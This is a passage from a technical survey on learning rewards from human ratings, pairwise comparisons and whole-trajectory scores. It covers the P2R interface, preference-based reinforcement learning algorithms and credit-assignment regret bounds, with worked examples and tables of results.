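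The errors thus shrink at the same rate, and the better method depends on the noise levels, not on the number of items or answers. But the theorem doesn't locate the threshold precisely. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ_c = 2, the factor for comparisons could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 280. Comparisons are then certain to be better only if ratings are at least 17 times as noisy, and ratings are certain to be better only if they are at most about 1% as noisy as comparisons.

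For a single pair of items, one can calculate more exactly how informative a comparison is by using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows an estimate. The table compares a yes-or-no answer with a numeric measurement of the same difference under the same Gaussian noise.

| True difference, in standard deviations of the noise | Information in a comparison, as a share of the numeric measurement |
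|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

About 1.6 comparisons of two nearly equal items give as much information about their difference as one numeric measurement of it. A comparison with an obvious answer gives very little information, so the choice of pairs matters as much as their number.

Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise first, by collecting a few ratings and a few comparisons on questions with known answers. They also tested how well small groups could estimate quantities. For each of three tasks, they repeatedly drew five people who had given ratings and five who had made comparisons, and fitted the corresponding model to each group's answers.

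| Task | Squared error, ratings | Squared error, comparisons | Rank correlation with truth, ratings | Rank correlation with truth, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.129 | 0.277 |
| Distances between cities | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.085 | 0.547 |
| Pitch of notes | 0.508 | 0.444 | 0.304 | 0.513 |

Comparisons gave a better ordering in all three tasks, but they gave clearly better estimates of the true values only for distances. For spelling and pitch, the differences in squared error were small relative to the variation between draws. The researchers also rescaled all estimates to the same range as the true values, which supplied a scale that comparisons alone often can't provide.

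Ratings and comparisons can also work together. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) considers a committee that wants to pick the best few of many candidates with a limited number of evaluations. Comparing random pairs early on wastes evaluations, because learning which of the two worst candidates is better doesn't help with the selection. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can identify the contenders, and comparisons can then put them in order. The paper's algorithm chooses the next evaluation by how much it should reduce uncertainty about candidates near the cutoff, relative to its cost. It did better than existing methods in simulations.

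### Robots trained on equal numbers of labels

Two studies from 2026 test ratings and comparisons in reinforcement learning. The tasks have many steps, but ratings and comparisons both apply to whole stretches of behavior, so the number of steps gives neither an advantage.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) propose R4, which learns from ratings such as "bad," "neutral" and "good." It repeatedly takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to bring the ranks closer to the ratings. They tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against an earlier rating method, RbRL, and three methods that learn from comparisons. Every method received the same number of labels. The table shows average final returns over five runs.

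| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | Best of three comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4, which learns from ratings, did better than every comparison-based method on all six tasks. But RbRL, which also learns from ratings, did worse than the best comparison-based method on four of them. The learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the form of the feedback.

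The simulated judge also gave ratings an advantage. It assigned each trajectory to a class according to its true return, without error. For the walking task, it used 16 classes at first and 10 later. A choice among 16 classes can carry up to four bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one.

Better returns did not always mean a more accurate reward model. On the cheetah task, R4 produced a faster cheetah than the comparison methods did, but its learned reward ranked trajectories less accurately. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward's ranking matched the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. R4 scored 0.60, and the comparison methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88.

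The other study's results were less clear. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns one reward from several kinds of feedback, including comparisons and five-level ratings. They tested each kind separately, first with 64 labels on grid worlds and 256 on the other tasks. A later test used 64 labels on every task except LunarLander, which again had 256. The scores below are averages on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is nearly optimal.

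| Task | Comparisons, first test | Ratings, first test | Comparisons, later test | Ratings, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 59.2 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 47.5 | 56.6 |

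In the first test, comparisons did better on the grids and ratings did better on the other three tasks. But ratings scored 20 points higher on the cliff grid in the later test than in the first, with the same number of labels, and on Acrobot, 64 comparisons did better than 256. Tuning and chance evidently affect these scores as much as the choice between ratings and comparisons. The margins of error on the grids in the later test are 5 to 12 points, so only the trap grid shows a clear advantage for comparisons.

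Combining comparisons with ratings helped on the grids when it also doubled the number of labels. On the cliff grid, 64 comparisons and 64 ratings together scored 91.9. With 64 labels in total, the combination scored 64.9, only slightly above either kind alone.

### What simulated judges can show about people

Both studies count a comparison as one label, but Kharyal and colleagues point out that their comparison methods would require a person to assess twice as many trajectories for the same number of labels. A budget measured in viewing time would favor ratings more. The extra viewing matters little for clips of one or two seconds, like those Christiano and colleagues used, but more for long ones. It may also explain why a 2024 study cited by Kharyal and colleagues found rating robot behavior less demanding than comparing it, while Shah's participants, who were mostly judging things they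 could take in at a glance, finished faster with comparisons.

Researchers also choose how accurate the simulated judges are. Baur and colleagues add random noise to both ratings and comparisons, but they describe the noise in a comparison as a fifth as large as the noise in a rating, measured in reward per step. Kharyal and colleagues use a judge with no noise. Such tests can show which algorithm makes better use of labels from a judge with these properties, but not whether people are more accurate when rating or comparing. In Shah and colleagues' model, the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on which of the two people do more accurately.

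Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings from eight people, who watched clips of a robot arm and a hopping robot. Participants could choose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, but R4 still learned almost as well from these ratings as from simulated ones. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

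The study shows that ratings from people can work, but not that they work better than comparisons, because nobody in it compared clips. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to rate or compare the same clips for the same length of time, then train comparable learners on the results. Human tests of any kind are uncommon in this field. A review cited by Kharyal and colleagues found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but themselves.

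## Turning comparisons into reward labels for an ordinary learner

In the bandit reductions, an ordinary algorithm learned from comparisons by counting each win as a reward. That works when the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward. With a curved link such as the logistic, a policy with random outcomes can win more often than another and still have a lower value. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the reward from the frequency of wins instead. Their Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) gives an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm an estimated reward for each trajectory it runs, and queries the judge only when the judge's earlier answers aren't enough to determine that estimate.

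### How the interface produces a label

P2R needs to know the link function, and it starts with a class of candidate rewards that must include the true one. Before training, it runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as the reference for every later comparison. When the algorithm requests a label for a trajectory τ, P2R follows these steps:

1. If τ already has a label, return the same one.
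2. For every remaining candidate r, compute the difference r(τ) − r(τ₀). If the largest and smallest differences are less than 2ε₀ apart, return any one of them without asking the judge.
3. Otherwise, ask the judge m times to compare τ with τ₀, and record how often τ wins.
4. Find the difference in reward that would produce this frequency under the link function, and use it as the label.
5. Keep only the candidates that fit all the labels obtained from the judge so far. A candidate's squared errors on these labels must add up to no more than ε₀²/4.

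Suppose the courier's reward is x for taking the bridge plus y for going to the door, with x and y unknown and between 0 and 1. Let the reference trajectory be tunnel–locker and ε₀ be 0.1. The algorithm first runs bridge–door. Across the candidates, its reward ranges from 0 to 2 above the reference, so P2R queries the judge. If bridge–door wins 82% of the time, inverting the logistic link gives ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52, and P2R discards candidates whose x + y is far from 1.52.

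The algorithm next runs tunnel–door. Among the remaining candidates, y ranges from about 0.47 to 1, so P2R makes another query. A win rate of 62% gives a label of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. When the algorithm then runs bridge–locker, every remaining candidate has x between 0.96 and 1, so P2R returns a label without a query.

Two rounds of questions were enough for three trajectories because the reward has only two unknowns. With twenty choices instead of two, there would be more than a million trajectories, but P2R would need only about twenty rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

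Each round requires many comparisons, however. The proof requires every label from the judge to be within ε₀/(4√d) of the truth, where d measures the complexity of the reward class. With d = 2, this tolerance is 0.018. To reduce the standard error of the bridge–door label to that level, the judge would have to answer the same question independently about 21,000 times. No person would do this, so P2R is better understood as a proof about how much information comparisons contain than as a procedure for collecting human feedback.

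### Why the algorithm must tolerate errors

P2R's labels are inexact because the observed win rate is an estimate and step 2 can use any remaining candidate. With high probability, each label is within 2ε₀ of the true difference in reward between τ and τ₀. Subtracting the same reference reward from every label is harmless, but the errors could lead the algorithm to favor policies whose labels happen to be too high.

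Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every label is wrong by up to g(ε). P2R sets ε₀ to half of g(ε), so an algorithm that tolerates larger errors needs fewer answers from the judge.

With finitely many states and actions, it is easy to make an algorithm robust to small errors in the rewards. If each step's reward is wrong by at most ε/(4H), any policy's total reward over H steps is wrong by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best value under the wrong rewards is therefore within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε of the best value under the true ones. The algorithm must be run to accuracy ε/2 instead of ε, which takes about four times as many episodes if their number grows as 1/ε².

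Wang and colleagues also show how to make any algorithm robust. They replace each reward with a coin toss between 2H and −2H whose average equals the reward. A small error in the reward barely changes the coin's bias, so the algorithm receives almost the same tosses as without the error. But this protects only against errors of up to 1/C, where C is the number of episodes. P2R's query bound then grows with C², so the reduction needs few queries only for algorithms that are already robust.

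### Why the number of questions is limited

The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep being surprised by an unknown function from a known class. A trajectory is a surprise at scale ε′ if two candidate rewards differ by at least ε′ on it, even though their squared differences on all the earlier trajectories add up to at most ε′². The eluder dimension at scale ε₀ is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is a surprise at the same scale ε′, for some ε′ ≥ ε₀.

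Whenever P2R queries the judge about a trajectory, at least one remaining candidate differs from the true reward by more than ε₀ on that trajectory, even though both fit the earlier answers. The eluder dimension d limits how many trajectories in a sequence can meet this condition, so P2R queries the judge about at most d trajectories. For rewards that are linear in known features, d is roughly the number of features.

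Multiplying d by the number of repetitions gives Wang and colleagues' main theorem about P2R. Suppose an algorithm is g(ε)-robust and finds a policy within ε of the best in C(ε) episodes. With P2R in place of real rewards, it does so, with high probability, using

- C(ε) episodes, the same number as before, and
- about d²/(α²g(ε)²) queries, where α is the smallest slope of the link function.

One factor of d comes from the number of trajectories that P2R queries. The other arises because label errors accumulate, so with more labels, each has to be more accurate, or the true reward might fail the test in step 5.

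Comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant, and the dimension d in the theorem must also account for that constant. For linear rewards, the constant acts like one extra feature. For arbitrary classes, the available bound on the larger dimension is H·d^1.5/ε₀, up to a constant factor, where d is now the dimension without the added constant. Using this bound would make the query guarantee much weaker.

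### Asking about everything, or fitting the reward first

A simpler reduction would ask the judge about every sample. It wouldn't need extra episodes either, but the judge's workload would grow with the number of episodes. Training would also have to stop for answers at every iteration, while P2R stops at most d times.

Another option is to fit the whole reward first and then train on it, as developers often do with language models. Wang and colleagues object that, without good existing data, finding trajectories that reveal the whole reward is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning. P2R leaves exploration to the reinforcement learning algorithm that uses its rewards, and the judge only has to evaluate trajectories that this algorithm runs.

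Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what it takes to fit the reward first when it is linear in known features. Their method, REGIME, has four stages:

1. Learn a model of the environment that is accurate, on average, for every policy under consideration.
2. Repeatedly choose two policies whose expected features differ in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered, and run each chosen pair once.
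3. Ask the judge to compare all the resulting pairs of trajectories in a single batch.
4. Fit the reward to the answers, and find the policy that is best for it.

The bound on the number of comparisons grows as d²/ε², multiplied by powers of H and a factor for the link's slope, and doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. The first stage requires extra exploration because the learner doesn't know which parts of the environment matter. But many people can compare trajectories at once, and the same trajectories can be used to learn other rewards. Choosing pairs for coverage also guards against the gaps in early clips that hurt Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent.

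### A small problem in numbers

For problems with S states and A actions, and comparisons between single steps, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with UCBVI-BF, a standard algorithm that explores by adding an uncertainty bonus to its value estimates. The combination needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) queries. The table gives these numbers for 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

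| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | H³SA/ε² | 5 million |
| Steps in those episodes | H⁴SA/ε² | 50 million |
| Queries, ignoring the slope (α = 1) | H²S²A²/ε² | 25 million |
| Queries, Bradley–Terry judge (α ≈ 0.197) | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) | 650 million |

The query bound is five times the number of episodes even without the slope factor, and 130 times with it. In this problem, the query bound and the number of episodes both grow as 1/ε², so their ratio, SA/(Hα²), doesn't change with the precision required. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the number of queries doesn't scale with the number of episodes the algorithm needs, which is true in the sense that C(ε) doesn't appear in the query bound.

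The bound is also loose here. It allows 500,000/α² questions about each of the 50 state–action pairs, because P2R uses a general test that works for any class of rewards. With so few pairs, a learner could skip the test and ask about each pair until its label was accurate to within about ε/H. That takes about H²/(α²ε²) questions per pair, or 500,000/α² in total, which is 13 million for the Bradley–Terry judge.

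P2R is more useful when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If there are 10,000 states instead of 10, but the reward is linear in five known features, the bound on episodes rises to 5 billion while the bound on queries falls to 250,000/α², or about 6.5 million. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for GOLF, an algorithm that can handle problems with too many states to list because it generalizes across states.

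### Whole trajectories need a different algorithm

Both results rely on comparisons between single steps. The courier's judge would have to say whether taking the bridge is better than, for example, leaving a parcel in the locker, considering only the immediate reward of each action. People may find this unnatural, since they often judge an action by its consequences.

If the judge compares whole trajectories, the learning algorithm must learn from trajectory scores, which rules out UCBVI-BF. The theorem then guarantees that the algorithm needs no more episodes with comparisons than with scores. There is no such guarantee relative to a learner that receives per-step rewards, which can need exponentially fewer episodes in the two-step problems described earlier.

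The result is strong relative to trajectory scores, though. Exact scores can always stand in for comparisons, and P2R lets comparisons stand in for scores in any robust algorithm, as long as the link function is known and never flat. Chen and colleagues, in their work on learning from outcomes, reach a similar conclusion without an interface. In their algorithm for trajectory scores, they replace the reward-fitting loss with one for comparisons, and the guarantee on the number of episodes stays the same.

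For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues run P2R with optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE). OMLE keeps a set of environments and rewards that fit the data so far. In each round it finds the policy with the highest value under any of them, runs it, and discards the environments and rewards that fit the new data badly. It tolerates label errors of about ε/√d, so the number of queries grows as d³/(α²ε²). Wang and colleagues call their method for finitely many states and single-step comparisons computationally efficient, but they do not say the same of this one.

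### Fewer questions without the interface

Wang and colleagues attribute the d³ to P2R treating the algorithm as a black box. P2R must produce an accurate label for each trajectory it queries, even if the algorithm could have learned from less accurate labels. Their alternative, P-OMLE, builds the comparisons into OMLE. In each round it runs one new trajectory and compares it with the reference once. It then keeps the rewards that make all the comparison results so far nearly as likely as the best-fitting reward does. No single label has to be accurate, so P-OMLE doesn't have to repeat a comparison thousands of times.

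The part of the query bound that comes from learning the reward is now H²d·ln|R|/(α²ε²), where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement from cubic to linear growth in d. For linear rewards, however, ln|R| is roughly proportional to d, because the number of candidates in a fine grid grows exponentially with d. The new bound therefore grows as H²d², compared with d³ before, so it is smaller only if d is larger than about H², or 100 features for a task with 10 steps.

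P-OMLE makes a query in every round, so its query bound, unlike P2R's, includes the rounds needed to learn the environment. A small slope α increases its bounds on both episodes and queries, whereas with P2R it affects only queries. P-OMLE is also a modification of one particular algorithm, although Wang and colleagues expect that similar changes would work for UCBVI-BF and GOLF.

### Rankings of several trajectories

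A judge could also rank K trajectories at once. Wang and colleagues analyze this with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks the best trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way, and so on. With two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Under Plackett–Luce, comparisons between separate pairs in the same ranking are statistically independent. P2R can therefore ask the judge to rank K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ together, pair each copy of τ with a copy of τ₀, and get K/2 independent answers from a single ranking. This reduces the number of queries by a factor of about K, until one ranking supplies all m answers.

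Wang and colleagues suspect that this benefit "might be an artifact" of the model. Someone ranking five copies each of two trajectories will presumably put all five copies of the preferred one first, which gives no more information than a single comparison. The ordinary version of P2R has the same weakness, because it treats m answers to one question as independent. Asking m different people would make the answers more independent, but only if they all judge by the same reward.

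### Algorithms built for comparisons

Before P2R, theorists mostly designed algorithms specifically for comparisons. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) lets a trajectory's score depend on features of the whole trajectory, not only on a sum over its steps. For example, a judge might dislike repetition, which per-step rewards can't express. In each round, the paper's algorithm, LPbRL, finds the policies that could still be the best, then runs the two whose expected features differ most in directions it is unsure about. If the learner knows the environment's transitions, the regret over T rounds grows as d√T, apart from logarithms and the slope factor. Numeric rewards wouldn't improve this rate, since the lower bound for linear bandits also grows as d√T. If the transitions are unknown, the bound gains terms that depend on the numbers of states and actions.

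*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends this line of work to more general function classes. But both methods are intractable because they search over a huge set of policies.

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) avoids this search by adding random noise to the fitted reward, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later did. Its algorithm, PR-LSVI, compares a trajectory from the newest policy with one from the previous policy, rather than one from a fixed reference, so both sides of the comparison improve over time. It estimates how much two randomly drawn reward models disagree about the pair, and asks the judge only if that estimate is above a threshold.

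Lowering the threshold reduces regret but requires more queries. If the regret grows as T^(1−b), for some b up to one half, the number of queries grows as T^(2b). Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, b = 1/4 gives about 1,000 queries and a regret of about 32,000, while b = 1/2 gives a million queries and a regret of 1,000. An earlier lower bound for bandits shows that no algorithm can improve this tradeoff in T.

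The other factors are too large to ignore in practice. With ten features and ten steps, one term in the regret bound is at least 10^14, while a learner can lose at most 20 per round with its two trajectories. The guarantee is therefore not useful until after trillions of rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the bound's dependence on the number of features and steps may be loose.

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) replaces the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are. Its algorithm, PROSTO, also explores with random noise, and it learns from one comparison per round. PROSTO's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average performance approaches the best possible, but it can do so very slowly. If states and actions together have five dimensions and the kernel's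 smoothness parameter is 2.5, the regret bound grows as K^(11/12) over K rounds. At that rate, halving the average loss takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

PROSTO runs in time polynomial in K. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, the only algorithm with a comparable guarantee for per-step rewards has no known implementation that runs in polynomial time in K. A learner with per-step rewards could therefore generate comparisons from them and run PROSTO, discarding information to make the computation manageable.

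| Method | Assumption about the reward | Assumption about the environment | Link function | Efficient to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | Linear in known features of the whole trajectory | Finitely many states and actions | Logistic | No |
| PR-LSVI | Linear in known features of each step | Transitions linear in the same features | Known, with bounded slope | Yes, with a logistic link |
| PROSTO | Smooth, as measured by a known kernel | Transitions smooth under the same kernel | Logistic | Yes |
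| P2R | Belongs to a known class with small eluder dimension | Whatever the algorithm on top requires | Known, never flat | Depends on the algorithm on top |

All four guarantees get worse as the smallest slope of the link function shrinks. Wang and colleagues conjecture that only the slope near the comparisons that matter should affect the guarantees. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves a result of this kind for single decisions, where the smallest slope affects only a lower-order term of the regret. For language models, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents the first online algorithm whose bound doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

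## Learning which steps mattered from one score per trajectory

Comparisons can replace trajectory scores, but this helps only if some algorithm can learn from trajectory scores. Such an algorithm receives only a total for each trajectory and must work out which actions raised or lowered it. This is the credit assignment problem. If there are few states and actions, and each step's reward depends only on the state and action, much of the problem can be solved with algebra.

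### Solving for the step rewards

Suppose three steps have unknown rewards x, y and z, and each of three trajectories contains a different pair of these steps. The scores are x + y = 3, y + z = 5 and x + z = 4. Adding the equations and halving gives x + y + z = 6, and subtracting each score from 6 gives z = 3, x = 1 and y = 2. The scores determine all three rewards, even though the learner never saw the reward for any single step.

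Real scores are noisy, so no set of rewards fits them all exactly. Least squares chooses the rewards whose predicted totals have the smallest sum of squared errors.

Some rewards still can't be separated. If steps u and v always occur together and their total is 4, their rewards could be 4 and 0 or 1 and 3. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy, because every policy takes both steps or neither. The usual version of least squares, which adds a small penalty on large rewards, assigns about 2 to each. The courier's rewards have the same harmless ambiguity, since reward can move between the crossing and the delivery without changing any total.

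The algebra requires the learner to see which steps each trajectory contained. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) proves that a learner that sees only the score must, on some problems, have regret of at least about A^(H/2)·√T over T episodes, even with only two states per step. Here A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode. With two actions and twenty steps, A^(H/2) is 1,024.

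### Choosing a policy as a linear bandit problem

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for learning from one score per trajectory. With S states and A actions, there are SA unknown rewards, one for each state–action pair. The learner counts how often each pair occurred in an episode. The episode's score is the sum of each count times that pair's reward, plus noise, so the learner can estimate every reward by regressing the scores on the counts.

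A policy's value is likewise its expected counts times the rewards. If the learner knows the transitions, it can calculate the expected counts for any policy. Choosing a policy then means choosing a point in a space with SA dimensions, and the payoff is a linear function of that point. This is a linear bandit problem, for which good algorithms already existed. Efroni and colleagues use the actual counts in the regression instead of the expected ones, so the method still works when the learner has to estimate the transitions.

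Their first algorithm is optimistic. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each policy's estimated value and follows the policy with the highest total. With known transitions, its regret over K episodes grows as SAH√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. But finding the policy with the highest total is computationally hard.

For example, if steps u and v have always occurred together so far, the learner can estimate the sum of their rewards well but not each reward separately. A trajectory with both steps then needs almost no bonus, but one with only u or only v needs a large bonus. The right bonus for v therefore depends on whether u came earlier. Standard planning works backward from the last step and considers each state separately, so it can't use a bonus that depends on the history. Searching over whole policies instead means maximizing a convex function, which is NP-hard in general.

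Efroni and colleagues' second algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which explores by adding random noise to the estimated rewards, as Wu and Sun's method later did. The noise has the same correlations as the estimation errors, so a draw that raises u by 1 lowers v by about 1. Trajectories with both steps therefore keep their estimated score, while those with only one look better or worse at random, and the learner sometimes tries them. Each state–action pair still has a single reward, so standard planning finds the best policy. If the transitions are unknown, the algorithm adds an ordinary bonus for rarely visited pairs, and its regret grows as S²A^1.5·H^1.5·√K, as long as SA is at least H.

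The table compares these bounds with H√(SAK), the best possible regret for per-step rewards, in a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. The last column gives the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss down to 1 out of a possible 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Feedback | Transitions | Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | Unknown | Best possible | H√(SAK) | 5,000 |
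| Trajectory scores | Known | Optimistic, computationally hard | SAH√K | 250,000 |
| Trajectory scores | Known | Thompson sampling | (SA)^1.5·H√K | 12.5 million |
| Trajectory scores | Unknown | Thompson sampling | S²A^1.5·H^1.5·√K | 1.25 billion |

The regret bound in the last row is S^1.5·A·√H times the bound in the first row, a factor of 500 here. A factor of √(SA) comes from treating the problem as a general linear bandit, another √(SA) from using Thompson sampling to make the computation manageable, and √(SH) from learning the transitions. These are only upper bounds, and Efroni and colleagues left open whether the structure of the problem would allow better ones.

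### When the total is as informative as its parts

At least part of the loss was avoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) improved the dependence on H for tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) then extended the approach to rewards that are linear in d known features. Its algorithm starts with a set of policies chosen to measure every direction of the reward reasonably well, then chooses policies optimistically. With known transitions, its regret grows as d√(HK), and Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound in the same paper. A tabular problem is the special case d = SA, so this bound is smaller than Efroni and colleagues' by a factor of √H.

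The rate is the same whether the learner sees one total or a reward after every step. Suppose all ten steps of a trajectory have the same unknown reward, and each observation has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Averaging ten separate rewards gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.32. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so dividing the total by 10 also gives a standard error of about 0.32.

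Per-step rewards could still help in tabular problems, where each one measures a single unknown. In the examples behind Liu and colleagues' lower bound, each step's reward mixes all d unknowns, so a learner has to disentangle them even with per-step rewards. Their result also assumes that the reward function is the same at every step and that the noise is independent between steps. For tabular problems with unknown transitions, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Zhang and coauthors that uses tighter confidence regions for the rewards and has nearly optimal regret.

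### Improving actions without estimating step rewards

A learner can also skip the step rewards and adjust its policy directly. The classic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, runs an episode and changes the probability of every action in it, by an amount proportional to the score. In symbols, the gradient of a policy's value is the average of

(∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_H|s_H)) × (total reward),

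where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Only the total reward appears in this formula, so the method runs unchanged on trajectory scores.

A single update can make the worse action more likely. After bridge–locker, which scores 1, the courier becomes more likely to use the locker, although the door is better. But bridge–door scores 1.5, so its update toward the door is larger. Over many episodes, the average update favors the door.

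*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) turns this observation into an algorithm with a regret guarantee. ("Aggregate bandit feedback" is another name for trajectory scores.) Methods of this kind usually compare actions by Q, the expected loss from the current step onward, which a trajectory score doesn't reveal. The algorithm instead uses U, the expected loss over the whole episode given that the learner reaches a certain state at a certain step and takes a certain action. U and Q differ by the expected loss before that step. The action can't affect that earlier loss, so the difference is the same for every action in that state, and U ranks the actions in the same order as Q.

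In the courier's case, trajectories that reach the front of the building average 1.5 when the courier chooses the door and 1 when it chooses the locker. Both averages include the 1 earned on the bridge, so the difference of 0.5 is what the door adds. The algorithm estimates U for a state and action by dividing an episode's total by the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. If the courier didn't take that action in that state during the episode, the estimate is zero. The algorithm then shifts probability toward actions with lower estimated losses.

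Plain policy gradients fail when good outcomes are hard to find. Suppose a task has twenty two-way choices and only one sequence earns a reward. A random policy finds that sequence about once in a million episodes, and until then every score is zero, so the policy doesn't change. Efroni and colleagues cite a proof that the number of episodes policy gradients need can grow exponentially with H, the number of steps in an episode. Per-step rewards wouldn't help here, because they would be zero too. But if the learner can tell from the state how far it has got, it can find the rewarded sequence much sooner by seeking out rarely visited states.

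Efroni and colleagues conjectured that an exploration bonus would solve the problem for REINFORCE. Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm uses such a bonus, and its regret is polynomial in H even when the transitions are unknown.

### Noise that affects every step

Lancewicki and Mansour allow the losses to differ from step to step and to change arbitrarily between episodes. With known transitions, their regret grows as H²√(SAK) when SA is at least H², and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With per-step losses, the best possible regret is H√(SAK). In this setting, receiving only one score per episode therefore multiplies the regret by H. For a ten-step task, the regret is ten times as large, and reaching the same average loss takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

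The lower bound builds on *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017), which considers a learner that plays H separate bandit games at once, with A arms each, and sees only the total loss. In each round, the construction adds the same random amount to every game's loss. A rater in a bad mood could have this effect by marking down every part of a trip equally.

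Shared noise of this kind distorts a total much more than independent noise does. If each of ten steps has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, independent errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A shared error doesn't cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of 1. A learner with per-step losses could remove the shared error by subtracting one step's loss from another's, but a learner with only the total can't.

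The table gives Cohen and colleagues' bounds for H games with A arms each, leaving out logarithms.

| What the learner sees | Regret | Relative number of episodes for H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each game's loss | H√(AK) | 1 |
| Total loss, independent noise | At least H^1.5·√(AK) | 10 |
| Total loss, shared noise | H²√(AK) | 100 |

Cohen and colleagues used shared noise to disprove other researchers' conjecture that the middle row gives the true rate for total losses. Lancewicki and Mansour extend the construction to S states. Each episode starts in a random state, where the learner stays until the episode ends, and each state has its own set of games.

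Even the middle row reflects a difficulty that is absent from Liu and colleagues' result. Every game here has its own unknown losses, so a longer episode adds unknowns without adding observations. When all steps share one reward function, a longer episode gives the learner more evidence about the same unknowns.

Cohen and colleagues' construction needs noise that is shared within an episode, which Efroni and colleagues' model rules out. People's scores probably contain some of this noise, because moods and personal standards affect a whole judgment. The losses don't need to change arbitrarily, since the construction draws them from the same distribution in every round.

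The minimum disadvantage of trajectory scores is smaller when the transitions are unknown, because learning from per-step rewards is then harder. For rewards that stay the same between episodes, the best possible regret with per-step rewards is H^1.5·√(SAK) in Lancewicki and Mansour's notation. Trajectory scores increase the regret by a factor of at least √H and the number of episodes needed by a factor of at least H. Ren and Xie also found a factor of H for recorded data.

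Lancewicki and Mansour's upper bound for unknown transitions is H³S√(AK), still H√S times their lower bound. Some of this gap may have little to do with the feedback. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) studies a learner that doesn't know the transitions but sees the whole reward function after every episode. This feedback is much easier to learn from, yet the best upper bound so far, from the same paper, is still √H times the known lower bound.

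### Too many states to list

When there are too many states to list, a learner can use features to generalize between them. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that both rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The algorithm's regret grows as √(d⁵H⁷K), regardless of the number of states.

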